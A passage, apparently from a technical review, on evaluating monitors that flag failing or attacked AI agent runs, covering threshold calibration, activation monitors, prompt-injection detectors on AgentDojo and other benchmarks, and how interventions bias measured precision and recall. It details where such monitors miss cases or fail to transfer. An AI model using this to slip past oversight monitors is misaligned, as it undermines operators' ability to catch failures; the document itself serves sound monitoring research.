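A weaker guarantee needs fewer runs. If the threshold is the highest score among n successful runs, a new successful run has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring above it. With 19 runs, the FPR is therefore 5% on average over the sets of 19 that the evaluator might have drawn. But the evaluator has only one set, and there is a 38% chance that the threshold from that set has a true FPR above 5%.

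| Budget | Successful runs for 95% confidence | Successful runs for the average guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |

With the minimum of 59 runs, the threshold is the highest score, which is very strict. On average, only one new successful run in 60 scores above it, so an operator with a 5% budget would have an FPR of about 1.7% and miss failures that a lower threshold could catch within the budget. With 372 runs, the evaluator can set the threshold at the twelfth-highest score and still be 95% confident that the FPR is within 5%. The average FPR is then 3.2%.

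With fewer runs than the minimum, Sadhuka and colleagues' method sets the threshold at infinity. The monitor then never raises an alarm, so its FPR is zero no matter how good or bad it is.

The runs must also be independent, which repeated attempts at the same task are not, so hard benchmarks can yield too few independent successes. Naagarajan and Streif set their threshold using only runs they knew to be successful, and had 64 of these from 660 runs. That is just above 59, but some came from repeated attempts at the same task. Their other models succeeded too rarely on that benchmark to provide a reference.

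Confirming the FPR on new runs takes just as many. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a paper on predicting when agents will break safety rules, compares monitors on 72 recorded runs, of which 34 are safe. A language model used as a judge raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 55%. Even a monitor that raised no false alarms on 34 safe runs could have a true FPR of 8%.

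### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao tested activation monitors, which read a language model's internal states, in four settings, setting each threshold with 95% confidence and then freezing it:

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Alarm unit | Safe units for setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request is high-stakes | One request | 69 |
| LASR | Whether a model will refuse a request | One request | 372 |
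| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an injected instruction | One case, attempted ten times | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail its task | One task template | 23 |

Only the ST-WebAgentBench monitor predicts failure at a task, but the other settings test the same step from a score to an alarm. In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that reads activations, one that reads only what an outside observer could see, and a joint monitor that uses both. The joint monitors had these results:

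| Setting | AUROC | 5% budget: actual FPR | 5% budget: TPR | 10% budget: actual FPR | 10% budget: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

The small number of safe units explains at least part of why detection was only 64% despite an AUROC of 0.957. With 69 safe units, Gao had to use their highest score as the threshold, and the actual FPR was only 0.7%. More calibration data would have allowed a lower threshold and probably more detections.

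This explanation doesn't work as well for LASR, where Gao had 372 safe units and the joint monitor still detected only 72% of refusals at the 5% budget. The LASR test data also overlapped with the training data, but detection was 70.7% on the 762 new requests, so the overlap made little difference.

On AgentDojo, the monitor with the highest AUROC averaged the activations over the whole request. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injected instruction at least once. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the AUROC compares single attempts while the detection rate counts cases of up to ten attempts. The main activation monitor, which reads only the last token, had an AUROC of 0.803 when comparing cases and detected two of the 38. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance and therefore labels the evidence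 insufficient. The true detection rate of the first monitor, which detected none, could be as high as 9%.

All three main monitors exceeded the 10% budget on the test cases. The main activation monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and the other two on 15 each (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. Gao used the same agent, code and benchmark for both sets and split only the user tasks between them. Moving a threshold from a benchmark to everyday work changes much more than the user tasks.

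The choice of alarm unit made a large difference too. When Gao counted only one attempt per case and recalculated the threshold, the monitor without activations detected 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% budget. With ten attempts per case, it detected 2 of 38. More attempts give each case more chances of a high score on a safe attempt, which pushes up the threshold. (The cases also differ between the two counts, so the comparison isn't exact.)

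The FPR can also be much higher on one group of tasks than it is overall. At the 5% budget, the same monitor had an FPR of 2.7% across all AgentDojo cases, but both of its false alarms were on tasks involving the messaging app Slack, where the FPR was 14.3%.

The activation monitor's AUROC on ST-WebAgentBench was 0.874. Gao had 23 independent safe templates, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% false-alarm budget, and so set no threshold. The recordings contain 2,237 scored steps from 173 test runs, but many steps from a few templates can't replace independent templates.

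Gao also trained a LASR monitor to maximize partial AUROC, counting only FPRs up to 10%. Its full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and its actual FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Choosing by full AUROC would therefore have selected the worse monitor for that budget. Gao ran this exploratory experiment after seeing the test results. A separate version for the 5% budget reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

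Gao concludes that none of the four settings supports a claim that the alarms are ready for use. That conclusion is based partly on the project's own requirement to detect at least 80% at both budgets. An operator for whom a missed case is much worse than a false alarm could reasonably use a monitor that detects 64% at an FPR of 0.7%. The failed transfer on AgentDojo and the missing threshold on ST-WebAgentBench are more serious, because they would remain problems however an operator weighed missed cases against false alarms.

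### PrefixGuard and warning time

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that browse the web, serve customers and work on the command line, among other tasks. The monitor turns each step into a short structured record and sorts it into one of 16 or 32 learned categories. A small recurrent network, which carries a summary of the run from step to step, then updates its estimate of the risk that the run will fail within a chosen number of further steps, called the horizon. Huang and colleagues trained a separate version for each horizon, from three steps to no limit.

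They set thresholds for a 10% budget using each successful run's highest score and the average guarantee, with 136 to 1,111 successful runs per benchmark. In the September 2026 version of the paper, recall (the TPR) averaged over horizons is between 56.1% and 93.0%, depending on the benchmark. These are the results for the shortest and longest horizons:

| Benchmark | Runs that fail | Horizon | Actual FPR | Recall | Warning time |
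|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 78% | 3 steps | 7.4% | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| | | No limit | 9.1% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
| Tau2-Bench | 34% | 3 steps | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
| | | No limit | 10.8% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench | 73% | 3 steps | 9.0% | 74.1% | 5.9% |
| | | No limit | 10.1% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench | 68% | 3 steps | 9.5% | 96.4% | 22.4% |
| | | No limit | 10.9% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

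Warning time is the fraction of the run remaining when the alarm goes off, averaged over all failing runs, with missed failures counted as zero. An alarm on the last step counts as no alarm for both recall and the FPR.

On Tau2-Bench, the actual FPR was over budget at every horizon with each of three random seeds, and averaged up to 13.1%. Unlike the near doubling on AgentDojo, this excess is weak evidence of a transfer problem, because all 18 results depend on the same 718 successful runs for calibration and the same 718 for testing. With samples of this size, the actual FPR can easily be 1.5 percentage points off in either direction, and an error in the threshold affects all the results alike.

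Recall and FPR aren't enough to judge a monitor, because they don't measure how early its alarms come. One of the simpler monitors in the comparison, based on principal component analysis, learns which combinations of actions are usual in successful runs and flags unusual ones. It caught every failing run on Tau2-Bench, SkillsBench and TerminalBench, at an actual FPR of 6.9% to 9.9%, and beat PrefixGuard on both measures on Tau2-Bench and TerminalBench. But its alarms came with only 4% to 8% of the run left. On TerminalBench, where runs average 37 steps, that left one or two steps. Another simple monitor, a recurrent network whose only inputs are tool names and status codes, caught 99% of failing runs on TerminalBench at the three-step horizon, with 1.4% of the run left.

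How much warning an operator needs depends on the intervention. Stopping a run one step before its end saves almost no tokens, but it could block a harmful last action. If the damage happens before the run ends, warning time should be measured up to the damage. The robot study on calibrated probing therefore counts a detection as early only if the first alarm comes no later than the failure.

Some failures may not allow an early warning. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) reports that in five benchmarks of dialogues and agent runs, only a few turns strongly indicate failure, and these often come late. The versions of PrefixGuard that warn furthest ahead are those that predict failure at any later time, and they are also the most likely to be picking up task difficulty. Every task in the test data also appears in the training data, and the runs come from 17 agent programs and 39 models, so a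 monitor could score well by recognizing hard tasks or weak agents. Huang and colleagues note that performance on unseen tasks and agents has not been measured.

They also found that a monitor whose scores take only a few values may be unable to raise any alarms without exceeding the budget. In one comparison, they trained 48 simpler monitors, each with 8 to 64 states and one risk score per state. At the 10% budget, 25 of the 48 never raised an alarm, because successful runs reached the highest-risk state so often that any threshold low enough to raise alarms would have put false alarms over the budget. A language model that nearly always states its confidence as one of three round numbers could have the same problem.

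### Budgets of 1% and below

A 10% false-alarm budget is too loose for rare failures. At that budget, with PrefixGuard's results on Tau2-Bench at the unlimited horizon, precision would be about 8% at a base rate of 1%, and under 1% at a base rate of 0.1%. Yet Huang and colleagues use no budget below 10%. Gao uses none below 5%, and neither do Wang and colleagues for their software-repair monitor.

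Liu reports detection at a 1% FPR for fifteen prompt-injection detectors and two language models used as judges. They look for attacks rather than failures, but they are also programs that screen an agent's work as it happens. The share of injections that four of them caught varied enormously between benchmarks:

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
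| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

AgentDojo and τ-bench contain the outputs of agents' tools, while BIPIA contains emails, tables and code. Detectors' ranks on BIPIA had almost no correlation with their ranks on AgentDojo (0.01), and even between the two agent benchmarks the rank correlation was only 0.28. Liu attributes this to training, since detectors did best on inputs that resembled their training data. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

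These figures are somewhat optimistic. Liu set each threshold on the same harmless outputs used to measure the FPR, so the FPR is 1% by construction. That rate is also per output, so with 3.5 independent outputs per task, a monitor would stop about 3.5% of harmless AgentDojo tasks. A 1% FPR is still high when failures are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, a monitor with Horizon-Labs' 82% detection rate would have a precision of about 8%.

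None of these test sets is large enough to show that a monitor stays within a 0.1% false-alarm budget. That would require 2,995 independent harmless outputs. The largest set has 1,533, about half as many, and many of its outputs come from the same tasks, so they are not independent.

### Collecting enough failures

At a base rate of 0.1%, 40,000 runs contain 40 failures on average. To be 95% sure of getting at least 40, you need about 51,000 runs. That many runs include more than enough successes to set a threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm budget, but 40 failures give only a rough estimate of the true-positive rate. If the monitor catches 20 of the 40, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 34% to 66%.

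An evaluator can also certify the TPR by applying the sample-size rule to failures. If a monitor catches all of 29 independent failures, its TPR is at least 90%, with 95% confidence, but collecting that many failures takes about 29,000 runs at a base rate of 0.1%. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a paper on stopping agent runs early, uses separate data in this way to check which levels of recall it can guarantee for its monitors. The robot study's stricter method sets a threshold only if it meets limits on both false alarms and early misses.

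An enriched test set adds failures from other sources, such as harder tasks, weaker agents or planted faults, so the evaluator doesn't have to wait for enough to occur naturally. The evaluator can then recalculate precision for the real base rate, which means the test set doesn't need 40,000 runs to match that rate.

But the added failures have to resemble real ones in the signals the monitor uses. Liu's injections were all planted, and detectors that caught most of them on one benchmark missed most on another, so a detection rate measured on planted failures may not hold for real ones. Failures from a weaker agent may make a monitor look better than it is, since the recorded runs of coding and assistant agents suggest that weaker agents' failures are easier to spot. The base rate and the mix of failures that occur in use have to come from real work, because no enriched set can provide them.

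False-alarm rates transferred better in Liu's tests. A detector's rank by FPR on AgentDojo was a fairly good guide to its rank on τ-bench (a correlation of 0.67). But low FPRs on ordinary text didn't carry over to tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of emails and 66.9% of harmless τ-bench outputs. Google DeepMind had a similar problem with activation monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that one common design, trained on short inputs, raised too many false alarms on long ones. To test whether thresholds transfer, they chose them on different kinds of data from those in the final test.

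Successful runs for setting the threshold should therefore come from the operator's own work, where they are plentiful when failures are rare. A 0.1% budget takes about 3,000 runs, but the operator doesn't have to check the outcome of every one. A person can start with the highest-scoring run and go down the ranking until they find one that succeeded. Its score becomes the threshold. About three of the 3,000 runs would be failures, and if the operator skipped this check and one of them had the highest score, the operator would set the threshold too high to catch others like it.

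## Judging a monitor on runs where someone has already intervened

Nobody stopped the recorded runs described in the last two sections, so the evaluators could see which alarms were right. But if a person stops a run at step 12, no one finds out whether it would have failed at step 40.

Every run has one possible outcome with an intervention and one without, and only one of them happens. The other is the run's counterfactual outcome. Precision, TPR and FPR all depend on the outcome without an intervention.

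Courts have the same difficulty evaluating software that predicts whether a defendant will miss trial or commit another crime if released. When a judge detains someone, the court never learns what that person would have done if released (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) writes that the core of the problem is having to evaluate a new system on data collected under the decisions it is meant to improve.

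"Without the intervention" can mean that nobody intervenes at all, or that people keep watching the agent as they did before they had a monitor. The earlier sections use the first meaning for the base rate. The second is the right comparison for an operator deciding whether to add a monitor, because a developer sitting beside a coding agent, for example, would catch some failures anyway.

### Two faults in the record

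When a monitor correctly predicts a failure and a person intervenes to prevent it, the log records a success, so the alarm looks false. If every alarm were correct and every intervention worked, the monitor's recorded precision would be zero.

Interventions also distort training data, because a new monitor trained on the log would learn that runs with these warning signs usually end well. *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (2015) describes the same problem in severity scores for hospital patients. Treatment affects the outcomes used to train the scores, so they generalise poorly when treatment patterns change.

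The other fault makes the monitor look better than it is. When people notice a problem, they leave traces in the monitor's input. If a developer types "stop, that's the wrong directory", the monitor's score may jump, and if the run fails anyway, the alarm counts as a correct prediction even though the developer already knew about the problem. Hospital models that predict sepsis can pick up doctors' suspicions in the same way, so Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked at predictions made before treatment. Developers in the SWE-chat sessions often corrected or interrupted the agent, so everyday logs contain many of these traces.

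An evaluator can count only alarms raised before the first hint that a person has noticed the problem, so that such hints don't inflate the monitor's score. The first hint may come well before the recorded stop, for example when the developer asks the agent whether it is sure. The person may still have changed the outcome, and this method doesn't correct for that.

### A thousand runs, eighty of them stopped

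Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on 100 of 1,000 runs. The operator stops 80 of these and lets the other 20, chosen at random, continue.

| | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, stopped | 80 | unknown |
| Alarm, continued | 20 | 10 |
| No alarm | 900 | 9 |

The results depend on what the evaluator does with the 80 stopped runs:

| Stopped runs | Precision | Recall | FPR | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
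| Counted as successes | 10% | 53% | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| Dropped | 50% | 53% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Represented by the continued runs, each counted five times | 50% | 85% | 5.3% | 5.9% |

Counting the stopped runs as successes gives 10 true alarms out of 100 and 10 caught failures out of 19 known ones. Dropping the stopped runs gives the right precision, because the 20 continued runs are a fair sample of the alarms. But it still underestimates recall, because it removes four fifths of the failures that raised an alarm and none of the failures that didn't.

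Each continued run had a one in five chance of being left alone, so it represents itself and four stopped runs. Counting each continued run five times gives 50 failures among the 100 alarms. Adding the 9 missed failures gives 59 failures in total, so recall is 50/59.

How the operator treats stopped runs can change the decision to keep the monitor. At a threshold probability of 20%, the weighted figures give a net benefit of 37.5 per 1,000 runs. Counting the stopped runs as successes gives −12.5, which would lead the operator to switch off a useful monitor.

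Weighting doesn't create information, though. The precision of 50% still comes from 20 runs, and its 95% confidence interval is 27% to 73%.

### When only harmless-looking runs continue

Suppose a reviewer looks at each alarm before deciding whether to stop the run. Half of the 100 runs look dangerous, and 45 of those 50 would fail. The other 50 look harmless, and 5 of them would fail. The reviewer stops all the dangerous-looking runs and lets 20 of the harmless-looking ones continue, and 2 of those 20 fail.

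If the evaluator again counts each continued run five times, they get 10 failures among 100 alarms. They then calculate 10% precision and 53% recall, although the true values are still 50% and 85%.

If the reviewer had also let 10 of the dangerous-looking runs continue, chosen at random, about 9 of them would have failed. The evaluator could then weight each continued run according to its chance of being allowed to continue. That chance was one in five for dangerous-looking runs, which count five times each, and two in five for harmless-looking runs, which count 2.5 times each. This gives the correct total of 9 × 5 + 2 × 2.5 = 50 failures. The method works only if the log records how each run looked to the reviewer.

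Weighting can't help if reviewers stop every dangerous-looking run, because none of those runs has an observed outcome to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail here even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. The missing outcomes may be one reason. They propose using the consistency of experts' decisions to fill in some of these outcomes. For a failure monitor, this could mean treating runs that every reviewer would stop as failures. That seems reasonable where reviewers are known to be good, but the monitor's score then depends partly on whether it agrees with them.

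The evaluator can also report a range. In the example, anywhere from none to all of the 50 dangerous-looking runs would have failed, so precision is between 5% and 55% and recall is between 36% and 86% (ignoring sampling error). Ranges this wide may not be enough to decide whether to use the monitor. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also derives ranges instead of single values for cases where the decision-maker had information that is missing from the data.

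### Monitors that can raise an alarm at every step

Even runs recorded without interventions can give misleading results when a monitor scores each run repeatedly. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, work out what the usual evaluations of hospital alerts estimate.

The simplest method scores every time point separately. An alert counts as correct if the patient deteriorates within, say, the next 12 hours, and the evaluator totals the results across all patients and hours. But in use, the first alert would lead to treatment, so the recorded hours after it don't show what would happen with the alert system on.

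The method that Schuler and colleagues recommend for such data is first-alert evaluation. It counts each patient once, ignores all alerts after the first, and treats any later deterioration as predicted. Scoring a run by its highest step score, as in the previous section, does the same for agents. It gives two useful quantities:

- **The number of first alarms.** Up to the first alarm nobody has intervened, so the recording matches what would happen in use. This estimate is unbiased if the work stays the same and the operator ignores or switches off later alarms.
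- **An upper limit on the failures prevented.** The monitor can't affect a run before its first alarm or a run that never has one. At best, the intervention prevents every failure that follows an alarm, so the number prevented is at most the number of true alarms.

To turn the limit into an estimate, we have to assume something about how the intervention affects risk. If it multiplies every run's risk of failure by the same ratio ρ, the number of failures it prevents is (1 − ρ) times the number of true alarms. The monitor with more true alarms is then better, whatever ρ is. If some failures are easier to prevent than others, two monitors with 100 true alarms each can prevent very different numbers of failures. For example, if the intervention is a restart, a monitor that mainly flags tasks too hard for the agent will prevent few failures.

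To test the methods, Schuler and colleagues simulated "patients" as objects moving along a line. A constant force pushes them to the right, and a random one buffets them like wind. Crossing a point on the right is the bad outcome. The intervention is a strong push to the left, which can come too late if the object already has too much momentum. They evaluated four alert thresholds on recordings without interventions, then ran a simulated randomized trial:

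| Threshold | True positives, every time point | True positives, first alert | First alerts | Alerts in the trial | Outcomes prevented in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 289 | 702 | 908 | 907 | 606 |
| 0.4 | 324 | 348 | 435 | 495 | 74 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 98 | 136 | 152 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 13 | 21 | 24 | 27 |

Scoring every time point makes the 0.4 threshold look slightly better than 0.2, but in the trial, alerts at 0.4 prevented about an eighth as many bad outcomes. First-alert evaluation ranks the two thresholds correctly but understates the gap. The precision it measures is similar at both (77% and 80%), while the share of alerts that prevented an outcome in the trial was 67% at 0.2 and 15% at 0.4. Alerts at the higher threshold probably came too late.

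In the last row, the trial result exceeds the upper limit. Since 24 alerts can't prevent 27 outcomes, at least 3 of the 27 must be due to chance differences between the trial's arms.

Schuler and colleagues also applied the methods to hospital data, using a model that estimates each patient's risk of deterioration every hour. At an alert threshold of 1%, scoring every time point gave 3,637,960 alerts, almost 15 times the 248,356 from first-alert evaluation. Precision was 2.4% (87,320 true positives) when scoring every time point and 5.9% (14,626 true positives) with first-alert evaluation. They had no trial showing how many deteriorations the alerts would prevent. The choice of unit also affects ranking metrics. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per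 prediction for the same model.

The upper limit doesn't rule out net harm, because intervening can also cause failures in runs that would have succeeded. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 whose interventions lowered one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points.

### Censoring and weighting

In the example with 1,000 runs, the operator made one decision per run. A real run may survive several such decisions before someone finally stops it. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, give a general method for medical records, which carries over to agents:

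1. Choose the policy to evaluate, such as never intervening.
2. Cut off each run at the point where the operator departed from that policy, and treat everything afterwards as missing. This is called artificial censoring.
3. Estimate each remaining run's probability of getting that far without being cut off, given what the log showed at each decision.
4. Weight the run by the inverse of that probability.

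If a run has a one in five chance of continuing after its first alarm and a one in two chance after its second, it has a one in ten chance of continuing after both. If it does continue, it counts ten times. The evaluator then computes weighted versions of the usual measures, including the Brier score and AUROC.

The method depends on three assumptions. Exchangeability means the log contains everything that influenced both the decision to intervene and the outcome. Positivity means every kind of run had some chance of continuing. Consistency means a run recorded as left alone ended as it would have if no one ever intervened. A reviewer violates consistency by typing a hint into a run that is then recorded as left alone. The model used to estimate each run's probability of continuing must also be correct, unless the operator decided when to intervene by a random draw with known probabilities.

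Keogh and van Geloven tested the method on simulated patients and compared it with evaluating only those who had followed the chosen policy. For the policy of never treating, this simpler approach overstated how well the predictions ranked patients and made well-calibrated predictions look miscalibrated. The weighted results were correct when the assumptions held. In simulations that violated one assumption at a time, the weighted results were biased, but less so than those of the simpler approach in 58 of 64 comparisons.

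They also applied it to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver transplant, predicting who would die or become too ill for a transplant within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. They measured ranking with the c-index, a version of AUROC for events that happen over time. It was 0.749 for predictions without a transplant but only 0.561 for predictions with one, so how well a model ranks people can depend heavily on which action the predictions are for.

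### Predicting the missing outcomes

The evaluator can also use a model to fill in the missing outcomes. In the 1,000-run example, half of the runs that continued after an alarm ended in failure, so the evaluator could count each of the 80 stopped runs as half a failure. That adds 40 failures to the 10 observed ones, the same total as weighting gives. With more information about each run, a statistical model would estimate each run's chance of failure.

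*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2025) compares weighting, outcome modelling and a combination of the two. The combined estimate starts with the outcome model's prediction for every case. For each untreated case, it then adds the actual result minus the predicted one, divided by the chance of staying untreated. This estimate is called doubly robust because, in large samples, it is correct if either the outcome model or the model of the chance of staying untreated is correct.

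They tested the three methods on simulated data where the true AUROC without treatment was 0.784. Using the recorded outcomes without adjustment gave an estimate of 0.742.

| | Weighting | Outcome model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models correct | 0.782 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Model of who gets treated is wrong | 0.762 | 0.783 | 0.782 |
| Model of outcomes is wrong | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.783 |

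These errors are small, but ignoring treatment can also lead people to choose the wrong model. In another of their simulations, a predictor trained without accounting for treatment had an average squared error of 2.9 on recorded outcomes, and one trained for untreated patients had 5.5. For patients who were untreated, the first predictor's error was 3.6 and the second's was 1.0.

All three methods still assume exchangeability, positivity and consistency. Comparing their results is a partial check on the weighting and outcome models they use. Boyer and colleagues tested how well a model predicts heart attacks and strokes in people who don't take statins. They estimated an AUROC of 0.778 by weighting, 0.727 by outcome modelling and 0.751 by the combination. The three estimates should be about the same if the weighting and outcome models are both correct, so Boyer and colleagues suspect that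 at least one of those two models was wrong.

Boyer and colleagues mention in passing that weighting has an advantage when failures are very rare, because there are few examples from which to build an outcome model. Operators also know a good deal about how interventions happen, because they decide on them. But weighting gives noisier estimates, and it generally had the largest standard errors in Boyer and colleagues' simulations.

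Some evaluations take the effect of the intervention from earlier research. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, do this with models of cardiovascular risk, developed and tested on records of 4 million people in the UK. For a hypothetical 65-year-old woman, an ordinary prediction model gives a risk of 17.7% with blood-pressure drugs and 15.3% without, presumably because doctors prescribe the drugs to people at higher risk. Because the records alone can mislead in this way, Sperrin and colleagues fix the drugs' effect at a value from published research.

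But they then test the models on counterfactual outcomes constructed from the same effects, so any error in an effect is in both the predictions and the test. They acknowledge this and say that non-circular evaluation "remains challenging". Varying the effects made little difference to the results overall, but one of their models appeared miscalibrated when they tried Keogh and van Geloven's method as an independent check. That check was itself unreliable, because a few people had extremely large weights and the same assumptions produced treatment effects in the wrong direction. An evaluator who assumes that restarts rescue half of failing runs, and builds the missing outcomes from that assumption, has the same circularity problem.

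Sperrin and colleagues also show how a model that keeps predicting after an intervention can count the intervention's effect twice. With the drug's effect fixed, the woman's predicted risk on treatment is 12.8%. Three months later, the drug has lowered her blood pressure as expected, and the same model gives 11.1% because it subtracts the drug's full effect and also accounts for the lower blood pressure. The same could happen if a failure monitor lowers its risk estimate once because an agent has received a warning and again because the agent's next steps look better.

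### Watching for decline

Weights can also go out of date, because reviewers change how much they trust a monitor. To detect a decline in performance without estimating weights, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, recommend tracking the failure rate at each score among untreated cases, rather than overall measures such as AUROC. The 1,000-run example shows why: dropping the stopped runs made recall wrong but left precision correct, because precision concerns only runs with an alarm.

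This method works under either of two conditions. The simpler one is that, among runs with the same score, the decision to intervene is unrelated to how the run would have ended. The other allows a reviewer to use information that isn't in the log, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. For example, a reviewer who lets only harmless-looking runs continue might make a true precision of 50% look like 10%, a bias of 40 percentage points. If the measured figure then fell to 5% and the bias hadn't changed, true precision would have fallen to 45%. But if the reviewer had become stricter, the same drop could occur with no change in true precision. Feng and colleagues used their method on a calculator for the risk of nausea after surgery and detected a loss of calibration during the COVID-19 pandemic.

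### Silent operation, withheld alarms and saved states

An operator can avoid many of these assumptions by arranging to see the missing outcomes:

| Design | Runs whose outcome without the alarm is known | Preventable failures it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Silent operation | All | All |
| Randomly withheld alarms | A random share of those with an alarm | The same share |
| Rerunning from a saved state | Any that the operator can restore | None outside the test environment |

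In silent operation, the monitor scores live runs but nobody sees its alarms. This tests it on real work, with the real base rate and data feed. *The silent trial* describes such a test of a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the first silent test. The patients' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After corrections, its AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further silent tests.

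*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a large silent test, which covered 1,052 admissions over six months. But people still intervene during a silent test when they notice trouble themselves, so the outcomes show what happens under existing oversight, and hints of this can still enter the monitor's input. A silent test also doesn't measure what acting on the alarms would achieve.

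An operator can test a monitor while it is in use by leaving a random share of alarms alone, say 20%, and acting on the rest, as in the 1,000-run example. The operator has to make this random choice once per run. If they chose again at every step, a run with high scores at five steps in a row would have only a 0.03% chance of continuing, and almost none of the worst runs would continue.

This also allows a direct comparison between alarms that led to an intervention and alarms that didn't. Schuler and colleagues describe the full version, a randomized trial in which alerts are active for one group and suppressed for the other. *DEPLOYR*, which presents software for running models inside medical records, suggests comparing cases just above the alert threshold with those just below it. This works without suppressing any alerts, but the result applies only to risks near the threshold.

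Withholding 20% of alarms gives up about 20% of the monitor's benefit. Monitor B from the earlier sections saves about $24,300 per 100,000 runs when a review costs $5 and a failure $500, so the test would cost about $4,900 per 100,000 runs. Precise results take a long time when failures are rare. To estimate B's precision to within 10 percentage points, the operator would need to withhold about 85 alarms. With 150 alarms per 100,000 runs and 20% of them withheld, that takes about 285,000 runs.

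The operator can reduce the harm from withholding alarms by withholding more of those with scores near the threshold and fewer of those with high scores. If the scores are calibrated, leaving a run alone is almost as good as intervening when its risk is close to p_t. The weights correct for the unequal chances of being left alone, but very small chances make the results unstable, because one failure in a run with a 1% chance counts as 100 failures.

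When an alarm goes off, the operator of a software agent can save the files, the conversation and the state of the program, then run one copy with the intervention and another without it, which is impossible with patients. Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same saved state can lead to success once and failure the next time. Running several copies with the intervention and several without it lets the operator estimate the probability of failure in each case.

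*Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), which studies agents on long security tasks, matches runs that share a random seed for the environment instead of restoring a saved state. At a chosen point, one run gets a message meant to remove a suspected obstacle and another gets a placebo. The analysis compares outcomes within matched runs and records whether each run reached the intervention point, because agents may behave differently before then even in the same environment. Copies from a saved state don't have this problem, since they share everything up to the alarm.

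Reruns take additional computation, and some states can't be restored. An operator can easily restore a code repository, but can't restore a website that has since changed or undo the effect of an email that a customer has already read. If the reruns use a simulated environment, their results are only as accurate as the simulation.

### When withholding an alarm is too dangerous

Before withholding any alarms, an operator should estimate how many failures the test would allow and how bad they would be. For monitor B, withholding 30 alarms would let about 10 failures happen. At $500 each, they would cost about $5,000, which may be acceptable for better information. The test would not be acceptable if each failure could delete a customer's only copy of their data or expose medical records. The people harmed would often be outsiders who had no say in the test. Savings elsewhere would not make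 up for an irreversible loss.

Schuler and colleagues list "uncertain equipoise" among the obstacles to trials. Equipoise means real doubt about which group will do better. If an operator already has good evidence that acting on an alarm prevents serious harm, deliberately ignoring the alarm is hard to justify.

Running a monitor silently, with its alarms logged but not normally acted on, is no safer if people already rely on those alarms. It is easier to defend for a new monitor when existing protections stay in place. Even then, someone needs the authority to act on an alarm that points to imminent serious harm, and the log should record each such action as an intervention.

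For dangerous failures, it is better to use copies of the run in an isolated environment. Where that isn't possible, the operator can let the live run continue but block irreversible actions, such as deleting data or sending money, until a person approves them. If the agent then tries to delete the wrong database, the evaluator can count the attempt as a failure and end the run before any data is lost.

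## What monitors in use have shown

The best-documented monitors in use predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in hospital patients. A patient's stay corresponds to a run, and doctors and nurses act on the alarms. In its data centres, Microsoft responds to an alarm by moving customers' work off the machine that seems about to fail. OpenAI has also described monitors on its own agents, but has given far fewer figures.

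### The first Epic Sepsis Model

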